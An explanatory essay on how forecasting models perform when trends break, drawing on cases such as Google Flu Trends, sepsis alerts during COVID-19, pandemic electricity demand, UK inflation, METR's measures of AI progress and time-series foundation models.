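When a trend is stable, a model's past accuracy is a reasonable guide to its future accuracy, but that accuracy may be poor. A fair coin's chance of heads never changes, yet nobody can expect to predict more than half of its tosses correctly. But because the chance is stable, a forecaster can be about 95% sure that 1,000 tosses will give between 469 and 531 heads.

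In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially even though the laws stay the same. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, give the time for which a forecast stays within a tolerance Δ as roughly

T ≈ (1/k) × ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the error in measuring the starting state and k, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose an error in temperature doubles every two days. An initial error of 0.1°C becomes 3.2°C after ten days. Instruments ten times as accurate would postpone that by less than a week, and another tenfold improvement would gain only the same number of days again.

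A forecaster who doesn't know the laws can look for a past state that closely resembles the present and see what followed. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried this with old weather charts in the 1960s but found no good enough matches. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani explain that the record of past states must contain roughly (L/ε)^D typical time steps, where L is the range of each variable, ε is the precision required and D is, loosely, the number of independent ways the system can vary. At a precision of 5%, L/ε is 20. For tides, D is 3 or 4, so between 8,000 and 160,000 steps are enough, and people were predicting tides well from past records in the nineteenth century. If D is 6, the record must contain 64 million steps, and for the atmosphere D is probably in the thousands.

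This argument rules out forecasts that depend on the whole atmosphere repeating a past state, but not every way of learning from data. AI models trained on past weather now forecast it well, probably because local patterns recur even when the state of the whole atmosphere does not. However, these models have trouble with record extremes.

Human lives are hard to predict even when no break separates the training data from the test data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams predicted six outcomes, such as school grades and eviction, for American families when the children were 15. The teams had 12,942 variables on each family, covering the child's birth to age nine. They also had the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict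 them for the other half, so both groups came from the same period. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the training average. The best entries scored about 0.2 on two outcomes and about 0.05 on the other four, and a model with four variables did nearly as well.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes in the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with one variable was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes included whether the child's caregiver was married to the other parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to persist or, like height, to change in an orderly way. The child's sex and height percentile at age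 nine predicted interviewer-measured height as well as the best model did.

These scores do not show how much of the difficulty is due to chance. In Nautilus' *Can the path of a child’s life*, Ian Lundberg, a co-author of the 2020 paper, distinguishes irreducible error from learning error. Irreducible error comes from unforeseen events, such as a parent's death during the child's teens, and no method can remove it. Learning error arises when an algorithm fails to learn a pattern that exists.

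In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the error in predicting births is due to chance. Researchers in their contest used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Their models were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect model scores 1, and the best model trained on a survey scored 0.76. Sivak and colleagues then simulated people whose births depended on age, partnership, intentions and luck, including luck in conceiving and in carrying a pregnancy to term. Even with each person's age, partnership and intentions, a model scored only 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the sample and on how many births resulted from failed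 contraception. Some of that luck may be missing information, because the simulation treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as random, and a medical test might detect some of them.

Missing information made predictions worse in the same contest. The best model trained on population registers had an F1 score of 0.59, lower than the survey model's, although it learned from about 4 million people and the survey had fewer than 1,400. Part of the gap arose because births were more common in the survey, which raises F1, but the survey model also did better when both models made predictions for the same people. The survey asked people whether and when they intended to have children, and predictions based on that answer alone scored 0.64. Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people made little difference.

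The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* that AI could not have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this entirely to missing data, not to randomness, because such success depends on a vast number of factors and on how people influence one another. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he concedes that a powerful AI with rich data might give accurate probabilities for such outcomes, and that its ranges may narrow as AI improves.

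Sunstein also cites the Fragile Families Challenge, but it is weak evidence for a permanent limit on prediction. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that its results do not show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable, because larger datasets with more informative variables might allow better predictions. Better methods may help too. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. It correctly predicted both a person's next recorded event and their age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best rival. Most of the gain was in timing, since its lead on the type of event alone was only 61.6% to 58.2%. In the Dutch contest, however, a language model did no better than older methods.

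### Can a model learn the pattern of breaks?

Recessions and financial panics recur, so a model might learn patterns in the breaks themselves. Regime-switching models are designed to do this. In the simplest version, a series switches between two averages with fixed probabilities.

Suppose the average is 2 in ordinary times and 6 in a crisis. An ordinary period has a 95% chance of being followed by another ordinary one, and a crisis period has a 90% chance of being followed by another crisis period. In ordinary times, the forecast for the next period is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.2. The model can't be used to predict exactly when a crisis will start, so when one does, the forecast is 3.8 too low on average. Once the crisis is clear from the readings, the forecast becomes 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. That is 0.4 too low in nine cases out of ten and 3.6 too high in the tenth, when the crisis ends,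 so the errors average zero. The model that always returned to 2 would have kept forecasting too low for as long as the crisis lasted.

The objection is therefore right about breaks that recur. But the regime-switching model also depends on a stable trend, because its two averages and the switching probabilities must stay the same. It treats crises as recurring events, much as a seasonal model treats winters. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) surveys its use for recessions, panics and currency crises, all of which have happened many times.

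A model has far less data to learn from when a break has no precedent. *Regime-Switching Models* treats a permanent shift as the special case in which the probability of staying in the new regime is 1. One episode can't show whether the probability is that high. If a series has stayed in its first crisis for ten further periods, that is poor evidence that the crisis is permanent, because a 90% chance of staying each period would produce such a run 35% of the time. If the average now moves to 10, a model whose only regimes have averages of 2 and 6 will classify the new readings as a crisis and keep forecasting 5.6.

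Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, relax this restriction. Their method allows for new breaks during the forecast period and uses the sizes and durations of past breaks to estimate what the new ones might be like. A forecaster can then allow for a level the series has never had. The method still requires past breaks to be representative of future ones, and one or two breaks are a very small sample.

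### Why some laws outlast a break

Banks began paying interest on current accounts in 1984. Nothing in the data for Hendry's model resembled this change, so a regime-switching model would not have helped, but a better account of why people hold money could have. Money in a current account costs its owner the interest it could earn elsewhere. When the accounts paid nothing and the market rate was, say, 10%, keeping £1,000 in one cost £100 a year. If banks then paid 7% on the account, the cost fell to £30, and it made sense to keep more money there. The model's input was still the market rate, which did not reflect this fall in cost. Clements and Hendry note that whether the model breaks down after 1984 depends on whether the modeller corrects the interest rate for the new law. People apparently still responded to the cost as they had before, even though the amount of money they held changed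 abruptly.

Physical laws work the same way. A weight on a spring bobs with a period proportional to √(mass/stiffness). If the weight is replaced with one four times as heavy, the period doubles. A curve fitted to the earlier movement immediately fails, but the formula still gives the correct period when the new mass is entered.

A law of this kind describes how an outcome responds to its causes, and that response can stay the same even when some values of the causes become more or less common. If it does, and the model's inputs, X, include the causes that changed, an apparent break in the outcome is only covariate shift. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, the distance between the domains may be large, but λ stays small because one rule works in both.

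Choosing the right X is a large part of the task. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani give the example of BACON, a 1980s program that rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. The program was given a list of distances and times. Kepler had only the planets' positions in the sky, and had to work out that distance and time were the quantities to compare.

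A forecaster who knows the right law must still forecast its inputs. In 1983, even someone with a perfect theory of the demand for money would have had to foresee that banks would start paying interest on current accounts. Chaos also limits forecasts from known laws, as the doubling temperature error showed. Laws about people are less reliable than laws about springs because, as the economist Robert Lucas argued, people may respond differently once a policy changes.

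Past data alone may not show which relation will last. Before 1984, current accounts paid no interest, so the market rate was equal to the gap between the market rate and the rate on current accounts. A model that used either one would have fitted the earlier data equally well, and only someone who had thought about why people hold money would have had a reason to choose the gap.

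## How have estimates and forecasts held up when real trends broke?

Google Flu Trends estimated current flu activity from web searches. When Google's engineers built it, they faced the same kind of choice as the one between two interest rates, but with 50 million search terms. They compared these terms with only 1,152 official data points, looking for terms whose popularity had risen and fallen with flu. With that many candidates, some terms will match by luck and others because they are popular in winter. The engineers removed a few obvious ones, such as searches about high-school basketball, and kept 45. They could not tell from their data which of the 45 would keep tracking flu.

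### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figure for the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but about two weeks late. Google wanted the same figure without the delay.

The first version of the model missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which fell outside the usual winter season. The model had apparently been detecting winter as well as flu. Google updated it that year, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and, at their worst in the next season, more than double the official figure.

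A baseline built from the delayed official figures and the usual seasonal pattern had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Google's model. Even official figures that were three weeks old estimated current flu better than Google's model did. But a model that combined the searches with the official figures, and corrected for Google's recent errors, had an average error of 0.232, a quarter less than the baseline's. The searches therefore still held information about flu, and the problem was the fixed rule that converted them into a share of doctor visits.

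Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the overestimates than news coverage, the common explanation. Alarming coverage in the winter of 2012–13 may have added to the error by prompting healthy people to search for flu, but the overestimates began in 2011. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related search terms, and in February 2012 that it had begun to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could produce more flu searches for each case of flu, which would be a concept shift. The timing fits, but outsiders could not confirm the cause because Google never published the 45 terms.

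Few estimation models get feedback as good as this one did. The official figure arrived within weeks, and each week's error helped predict the next week's, so subtracting the recent error from each new estimate would have removed part of the bias. Google did not announce changes to the model until October 2013.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Many US hospitals use a commercial program, the Epic Sepsis Model, to score patients and alert staff when a score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived. Three weeks before, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 35% fewer patients (6,634) but 43% more alerts (1,363 a day), so the share of patients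 with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

Part of the share rose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day must reflect a change in the patients who were there.

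Wong and colleagues did not measure how many of the alerts were right, and that can't be calculated from the number of alerts alone. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports figures for another sepsis model across 31,951 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 3.3% of stays. The model raised an alert in 62% of those stays and in 12.4% of the others, or about six false alerts for every true one. Suppose the number of alerts from that model doubled. If this happened only because sepsis became more common, with both alert rates unchanged, about 32% of patients would now have sepsis and 70% of the alerts would be right. If sepsis was no more common and the extra alerts were all false, say because a new virus caused similar symptoms, only 7% would be right.

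COVID-19 probably brought some of both. It made many patients dangerously ill, and more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave went to intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues also point out that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might not have led to suitable care.

### COVID-19 case forecasts

People who forecast COVID-19 cases, unlike the hospitals, found out within weeks how wrong they were. From July 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of reported cases from dozens of teams. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million of these forecasts, which looked one to four weeks ahead. Their baseline forecast repeated the latest week's count, with intervals based on how far counts had moved in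 the past. They scored each forecast with a measure that penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it nationally.

An epidemic often grows or shrinks by a similar percentage each week until a new variant spreads or people change their behaviour. The change in that percentage is a break in slope, and its effect compounds. If 1,000 weekly cases start to grow by 40% a week and a forecaster assumes 10%, the forecast for four weeks ahead is about 1,460 cases and the outcome is about 3,840.

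Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks into four phases, using estimates of how many people each infected person went on to infect. The teams did worst when cases were changing fastest.

| Phase | Usual error | Accuracy of most teams | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Too low | Worst | Below 50% as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew |
| Peak | Too low for most teams, too high for several | Better | Mostly below 95% |
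| Falling | Too high | Second worst | Mostly below 95% |
| Trough | Often a further fall that didn't come | Better | Highest for nearly all teams |

The baseline predicts no change, so its central forecast is wrong whenever cases are rising or falling. It still beat most teams in those phases, which Lopez and colleagues attribute entirely to its wider prediction intervals. A team could predict the right direction and still score worse than the baseline because it was overconfident about how fast cases would change.

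The CDC posted its last case forecasts in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. They came from the Hub's ensemble, which took the median of the teams' forecasts. In most places, case counts fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals at every horizon, including one week ahead.

The teams had little warning of a turn from their data. Reported cases were among the earliest signs of spread, and internet searches, wastewater and surveys had at best modest or mixed value as earlier signs. Deaths were easier to forecast because cases rise before deaths do, and most teams' death forecasts beat the baseline. Only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. The relationship between infections and reported cases also changed as home tests spread, similar to the earlier example of the hospital's estimate.

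Two entries, the Hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1, beat the baseline in every phase. The ensemble did so despite its failure in the Omicron wave. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, which its team weighted by hand each week based on how they had done the week before. Its intervals had close to the right coverage in every phase, but the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so LNQ-ens1 was never tested on Delta or Omicron.

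### Electricity demand after the lockdowns

Power companies must match supply to demand almost exactly because they can store so little electricity. In spring 2020, demand in countries such as Spain and Italy fell more than 20% below its usual level, and its pattern over the day changed as people stayed at home. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to find forecasting methods that could handle such changes. Teams forecast the next day's hourly demand in an undisclosed city for 30 days in January and February 2021. This was ten months after the first lockdowns, so the contest tested how well models recovered from a break rather than how they performed in its first days.

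The baseline forecast copied the most recent day of the same type. Of the 20 teams that finished, only nine beat it by more than chance could easily explain, and the best five had errors 20% to 30% lower than the baseline's. Every team updated its models with the latest days' data, which the rules of earlier contests had prevented.

*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) compares the winners' models with and without such updates, which shows how much the updates helped. The winners fitted several models to data from before 2020, then either froze them or let the coefficients, the numbers that set the effect of each input, change with each new day of data. All the models, including the frozen ones, also had a small correction based on their errors over the last 24 hours. The table gives average errors in megawatts for a city that used about 1,100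 megawatts on average.

| Model | Early 2020, before the break | Early 2021, frozen | Early 2021, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression (past demand only) | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression (weather, calendar and past demand) | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| Additive model (similar inputs, with some curved effects) | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

After the break, the frozen linear regression did much worse relative to the autoregression. Its error went from 26% smaller than the autoregression's to 56% larger. Comparing the frozen model only with its own past record would miss most of this decline, since its error rose only from 19.9 to 22.8. The autoregression's error fell by almost half, so the 2021 period was probably much easier to forecast.

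After the break, the adapting linear regression had an error of 11.2, half that of the frozen version and smaller than that of any other single model in the table. Past demand kept its forecasts near the new level, and it also used the weather, which the autoregression ignored. The autoregression gained almost nothing from adapting, because its forecasts already followed recent demand.

In the contest, de Vilmarest and Goude combined many models and kept changing the combination by hand as results came in. They finished with an average error of 10.84 megawatts, and later calculated that keeping their first combination would have given 10.51. Weekly adjustment by hand seems to have worked better for LNQ-ens1, though nobody knows how much of its success came from that.

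### Inflation in 2021 and 2022

In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would peak at about 5% in April 2022. In February 2022 it raised its forecast for April to about 7.25%. Inflation that April was 9%, and it reached 11.1% in October. Both times, the Bank also forecast that inflation would later return to near its 2% target, much as the forecasts in the earlier example kept returning to the old average after the series had moved. Here, though, the rise turned out to be temporary.

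Some of the error came from the inputs. Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks after the February forecast and energy prices jumped, which no model of British prices could have predicted. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He reported in 2024 that the Bank's accuracy had worsened markedly, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had also done badly. A fault specific to the Bank's models is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But central banks tend to use similar models, which may share a fault. Bernanke also advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which showed its forecasts as bands of probability.

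### When progress speeds up

In all these cases, forecasters could agree in hindsight that the trend had broken, but they still disagree about whether the trend in AI progress has. If it has, progress sped up, and anyone who extended the old trend would have forecast too little.

METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can finish. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to finish it, and a model's score is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. (METR calls this score a "time horizon", which is unrelated to a forecast's horizon.) METR (2026) reports that on its first set of tasks, released in March 2025, the best model's score had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the revised set it presents, the best scores since 2023 doubled about every 131 days, or 4.3 months. Over two years, the score would grow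 about 11-fold at the first rate and about 48-fold at the second.

The two figures do not give a clean before-and-after comparison, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, and it notes that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the set contains. Scores for individual models are also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of its upper limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of the preceding few months might be a statistical artefact.

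A longer comparison is more informative. Starting from GPT-4's 4 minutes, doubling every seven months gives about 2 hours by February 2026, while doubling every 131 days gives about 18 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes 18 hours but not 2. At the seven-month rate, GPT-4 would have had to start at nearly 10 minutes to reach even 5 hours.

Some of the acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that improves steadily will therefore pass quickly from 3 minutes to 30 and take much longer to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the fast growth between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, which scored 40 minutes in December 2024, but it can't explain the growth after o1. Claude Opus 4.6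 came 14 months later, and even if its true score was only 5 hours, the doubling time was under five months.

METR also had to estimate how long many of the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the scores by a factor of 2.3. The true doubling time could also be different if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

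The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, which also shows progress speeding up. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI found a similar but smaller change in METR's series, which accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

Two straight lines will nearly always fit past data better than one, so a better fit is weak evidence of a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and measured how far each missed the next six months of data. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated this to the end of the series.

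They ran this test on four measures. For the capabilities index, METR's task lengths and a mathematics index, the best predictions came from separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML requires models to write working code in five attempts without outside tools, and AI companies have not concentrated on training for such conditions. It also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is little data for detecting a break.

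The result doesn't establish what kind of break occurred. On any one measure, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. A single change of pace and a pace that keeps increasing fit the past about equally well but imply very different futures. The break also doesn't quite coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, since the index's slope changes in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for dating the change assumes one breakpoint, though the acceleration may have been gradual. The measures aren't fully independent either, because they cover many of the same models and the three that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have trained models particularly for these subjects because a computer can check the answers.

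Progress may have accelerated a second time since then. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so an unchanged pace falls outside it. The finding depends on unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by the old pace, but the unreleased ones make that reading hard to maintain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case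 some of the acceleration is a return to an earlier pace. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

A trend measured on tidy test tasks may not hold for messier, ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks at the company that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these gains, though large, fall well short of what people predict by extending METR's chart. The length of task that OpenAI's agents finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations implied. However, four months is a short period, and researchers may have given the agents harder work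 as they improved.

On balance, the departure from METR's original seven-month trend looks real. It is too large to come from error in any one score, and it also appears on other measures. The current pace is much less certain and is becoming harder to determine. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), mentions both rapid progress and the growing difficulty of measurement in its full title.

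Expert forecasts have also shifted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two large surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Nobody can yet calculate the error of either forecast, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

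### Ordinary ageing and famous failures

Models can become less accurate over time even without a shock like a pandemic. The Wild-Time benchmark, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022, measured this decline on five datasets ordered by date, including news articles and patient records. Across 13 training methods, performance was about 20% lower on average on data from after the training period than on held-out data from within it. Holzinger and Colletti's 2026 experiments on two of the same kinds of task, yearbook portraits and scientific papers, found that the performance of newer networks still declines over time.

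An average loss of accuracy also doesn't show when the loss happened. A model that is right 90% of the time for five years and 50% of the time for the next five has an average accuracy of 70%. So does one that declines steadily from 88% to 52%. Only the second model's owner gets any warning, because its accuracy falls over years rather than all at once.

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often models break down, because people hear about failures that are expensive or that outsiders can check. Outsiders could check Google Flu Trends because it published its estimates and the CDC published the actual figures. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues observe that much forecasting is done in private. They mention the retailer Target's Canadian business, where flawed forecasts contributed to a collapse that cost $2.1 billion and closed 133 stores. Retailers whose forecasts stayed accurate through 2020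 had little reason to say so publicly.

Secrecy also hides failures, especially those that don't disrupt anyone's work. Michigan's nurses noticed the sepsis model because it interrupted them. If the pandemic had instead made it miss patients, it would have interrupted them less, and perhaps nobody would have complained. It is therefore hard to say whether the well-known cases make models look more or less reliable than they are.

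The Forecast Hub and the electricity contest are better evidence because the teams signed up before anyone knew who would do well. Seven of 22 teams beat a simple baseline in the Forecast Hub, and nine of 20 did in the electricity contest. However, 17 of the 37 teams that entered the electricity contest's test period did not finish, and the 20 that did may well have been the better ones. Both contests took place during a pandemic and gave the teams new data every day or week. Models may do better than these did if the break is smaller, and a good deal worse if they get no new data.

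## Do newer AI forecasters cope better with breaks?

The best teams in the electricity contest recovered from the lockdowns by updating their models with each day's data. Some newer AI forecasters can account for recent events without refitting. A time-series foundation model bases each forecast on the latest stretch of a series, a language model can use the latest news, and an AI weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere. All of them still apply rules learned from past data, so their accuracy after a break depends on whether those rules hold in the new conditions.

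### How a time-series foundation model works

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on many time series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. The best-known families are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) mainly tests TimesFM-3, the newest version of TimesFM, released in August 2026. The model has about 330 million parameters, and Google pretrained it on more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page visits, Google search popularity and artificial series.

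A user gives the model the recent past of a series, called the context. TimesFM-3 rescales the values, so that sales in millions and a rate in fractions have a similar scale, and cuts them into patches of 32 consecutive readings. It converts each patch into a list of numbers, much as a language model does with a piece of a word, and passes the lists through 20 layers that relate the patches to one another. For each future period it produces nine values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the predicted outcomes. The middle value is its central forecast, and the lowest and highest form an 80% prediction interval. The model's 330 million parameters, the numbers it learned in training, don't change while it forecasts.

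This may give the model an advantage after a level shift. The fitted model in the earlier example kept forecasting 5.2 after a reading of 6 because its long-run average was fixed at 2. TimesFM-3 has no fixed average for any series. If the context contains a jump and several readings at the new level, the model can respond as it learned to do with similar jumps in pretraining. The artificial series that developers use for pretraining include level shifts. The model still can't detect a break that happens after the context ends.

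### Forecasts made soon after a jump

Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series from nine known formulas, so that no model could have seen the data. One formula produces a level that drifts slowly and then jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The jump comes 70% of the way through the context, and the models forecast the 12 readings that follow the context.

The table compares TimesFM-3 with the naive forecast and with automatic versions of two standard statistical methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. Exponential smoothing gives recent readings the most weight, and ARIMA predicts each value from earlier values and errors. Each figure is the average error divided by the average change between consecutive readings in the context, so lower is better.

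| Readings in the context | Readings after the jump | Naive forecast | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | about 7 | 0.801 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| 48 | about 14 | 0.947 | 0.869 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| 96 | about 29 | 1.006 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.934 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.844 |

TimesFM-3 led by about 5% in the two middle rows and trailed slightly in the others. With only seven readings after the jump, it did no better than repeating the last value. So a user with a good smoothing method would gain little from switching.

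TimesFM-3 had a clearer advantage in its prediction intervals. The statistical methods' 80% intervals contained 97% to nearly 100% of the outcomes. These methods estimate noise from past scatter, so one huge jump makes them overstate the uncertainty of every future period. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89% of the outcomes. A shop that sets its safety stock by the upper end of the interval would hold much less unnecessary stock with TimesFM-3.

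The models did far worse on a series that had stopped growing. It rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 200 before the forecast began, and this time the models had to forecast 48 periods ahead. The series stayed near 200, but by the last period the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 146 for Chronos-2 and 98 for the older TimesFM-2.5. Their errors were about 8, 5 and 11 times those of the naive forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why the models forecast a decline, and a network with hundreds of millions of parameters has no single coefficient to inspect.

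Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the models on 101 real monthly economic series, forecasting January 2025 to June 2026 from the previous 20 years of data. ARIMA had the lowest average error (0.540, against 0.607 for TimesFM-3), though the difference could be due to chance. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because it extended a recent movement much too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. A person would know that a central bank usually cuts rates for a while and then stops.

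Results for one foundation model are a poor guide to the others. Across all nine formulas and four lengths, TimesFM-3's error on 12-period forecasts was at most 1.31 times the best method's. The worst figures for the other four foundation models ranged from 2.18 to 3.06, no better on the whole than ARIMA's 2.22. (The test did not include Moirai.) *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) used 30 datasets and 8,100 runs to look for a simple rule for when foundation models pay off. The length of a series, its seasonality, its noise and the similarity of neighbouring values did not predict this, so forecasters have to test a foundation model against the alternative on the series in question.

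### Test data that leaked into pretraining

Ebrahim and colleagues made their own series because the usual public test data often appears in models' pretraining data. They cite a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. About 94% of the datasets had appeared in at least one model's pretraining data. A model trained on the continuation of a series can partly reproduce it, which makes its error smaller than it would be on new data. Meyer and colleagues found that even a 0.1% overlap could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

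Leakage is especially misleading in tests of how a model copes with breaks. Suppose a modeller takes a model pretrained on data up to 2023 and tests it on a city's electricity demand in March 2020. Even if the pretraining data exclude that city, they may include demand in neighbouring cities, or road traffic and shop sales, from the same weeks, when all of these changed abruptly. The model could then reproduce a lockdown's effect using data that no model could have had in February 2020.

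Testers can avoid this problem in two ways, but both have limits. The model can't have seen data recorded after its pretraining, but those data may contain no large break. Generated data can contain as many breaks as the tester likes, but the model's pretraining may have included artificial series from similar formulas. Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3's lead over ARIMA was 4% to 6% larger on the formulas that no standard method matches. That could be because TimesFM-3 had seen similar series in pretraining, or because ARIMA is the wrong model for those series.

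### Language models that read the news

A language model can use information that doesn't appear in a series of numbers. For example, someone who read the newspapers before British banks started paying interest on current accounts could have learned of the change before it affected the demand for money, while a model given only past values of money could not have taken it into account.

Most AI event forecasters are general language models inside a scaffold. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes this as a program that leads the model through a long research process with instructions, tools and advice on when to delegate to other copies of itself. The system typically searches for news, checks how often similar events have happened (the base rate), considers how each outcome could happen and gives a probability. Many systems repeat this several times and combine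 the answers.

Prompting alone did very little to improve earlier models' forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. They measured the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and the models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. Telling the models to start from the base rate improved the score by 0.011, which could have been chance, and telling them to use Bayesian reasoning made it worse by 0.030.

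Newer systems can look up the base rates themselves. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, from Telling the Future, describes speed as their main advantage. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says a model can do in half an hour research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But forecasting from a base rate relies on the event's frequency staying stable. If it changes, even a careful count of past cases will produce a wrong probability, unless the model finds out about the change and adjusts for it.

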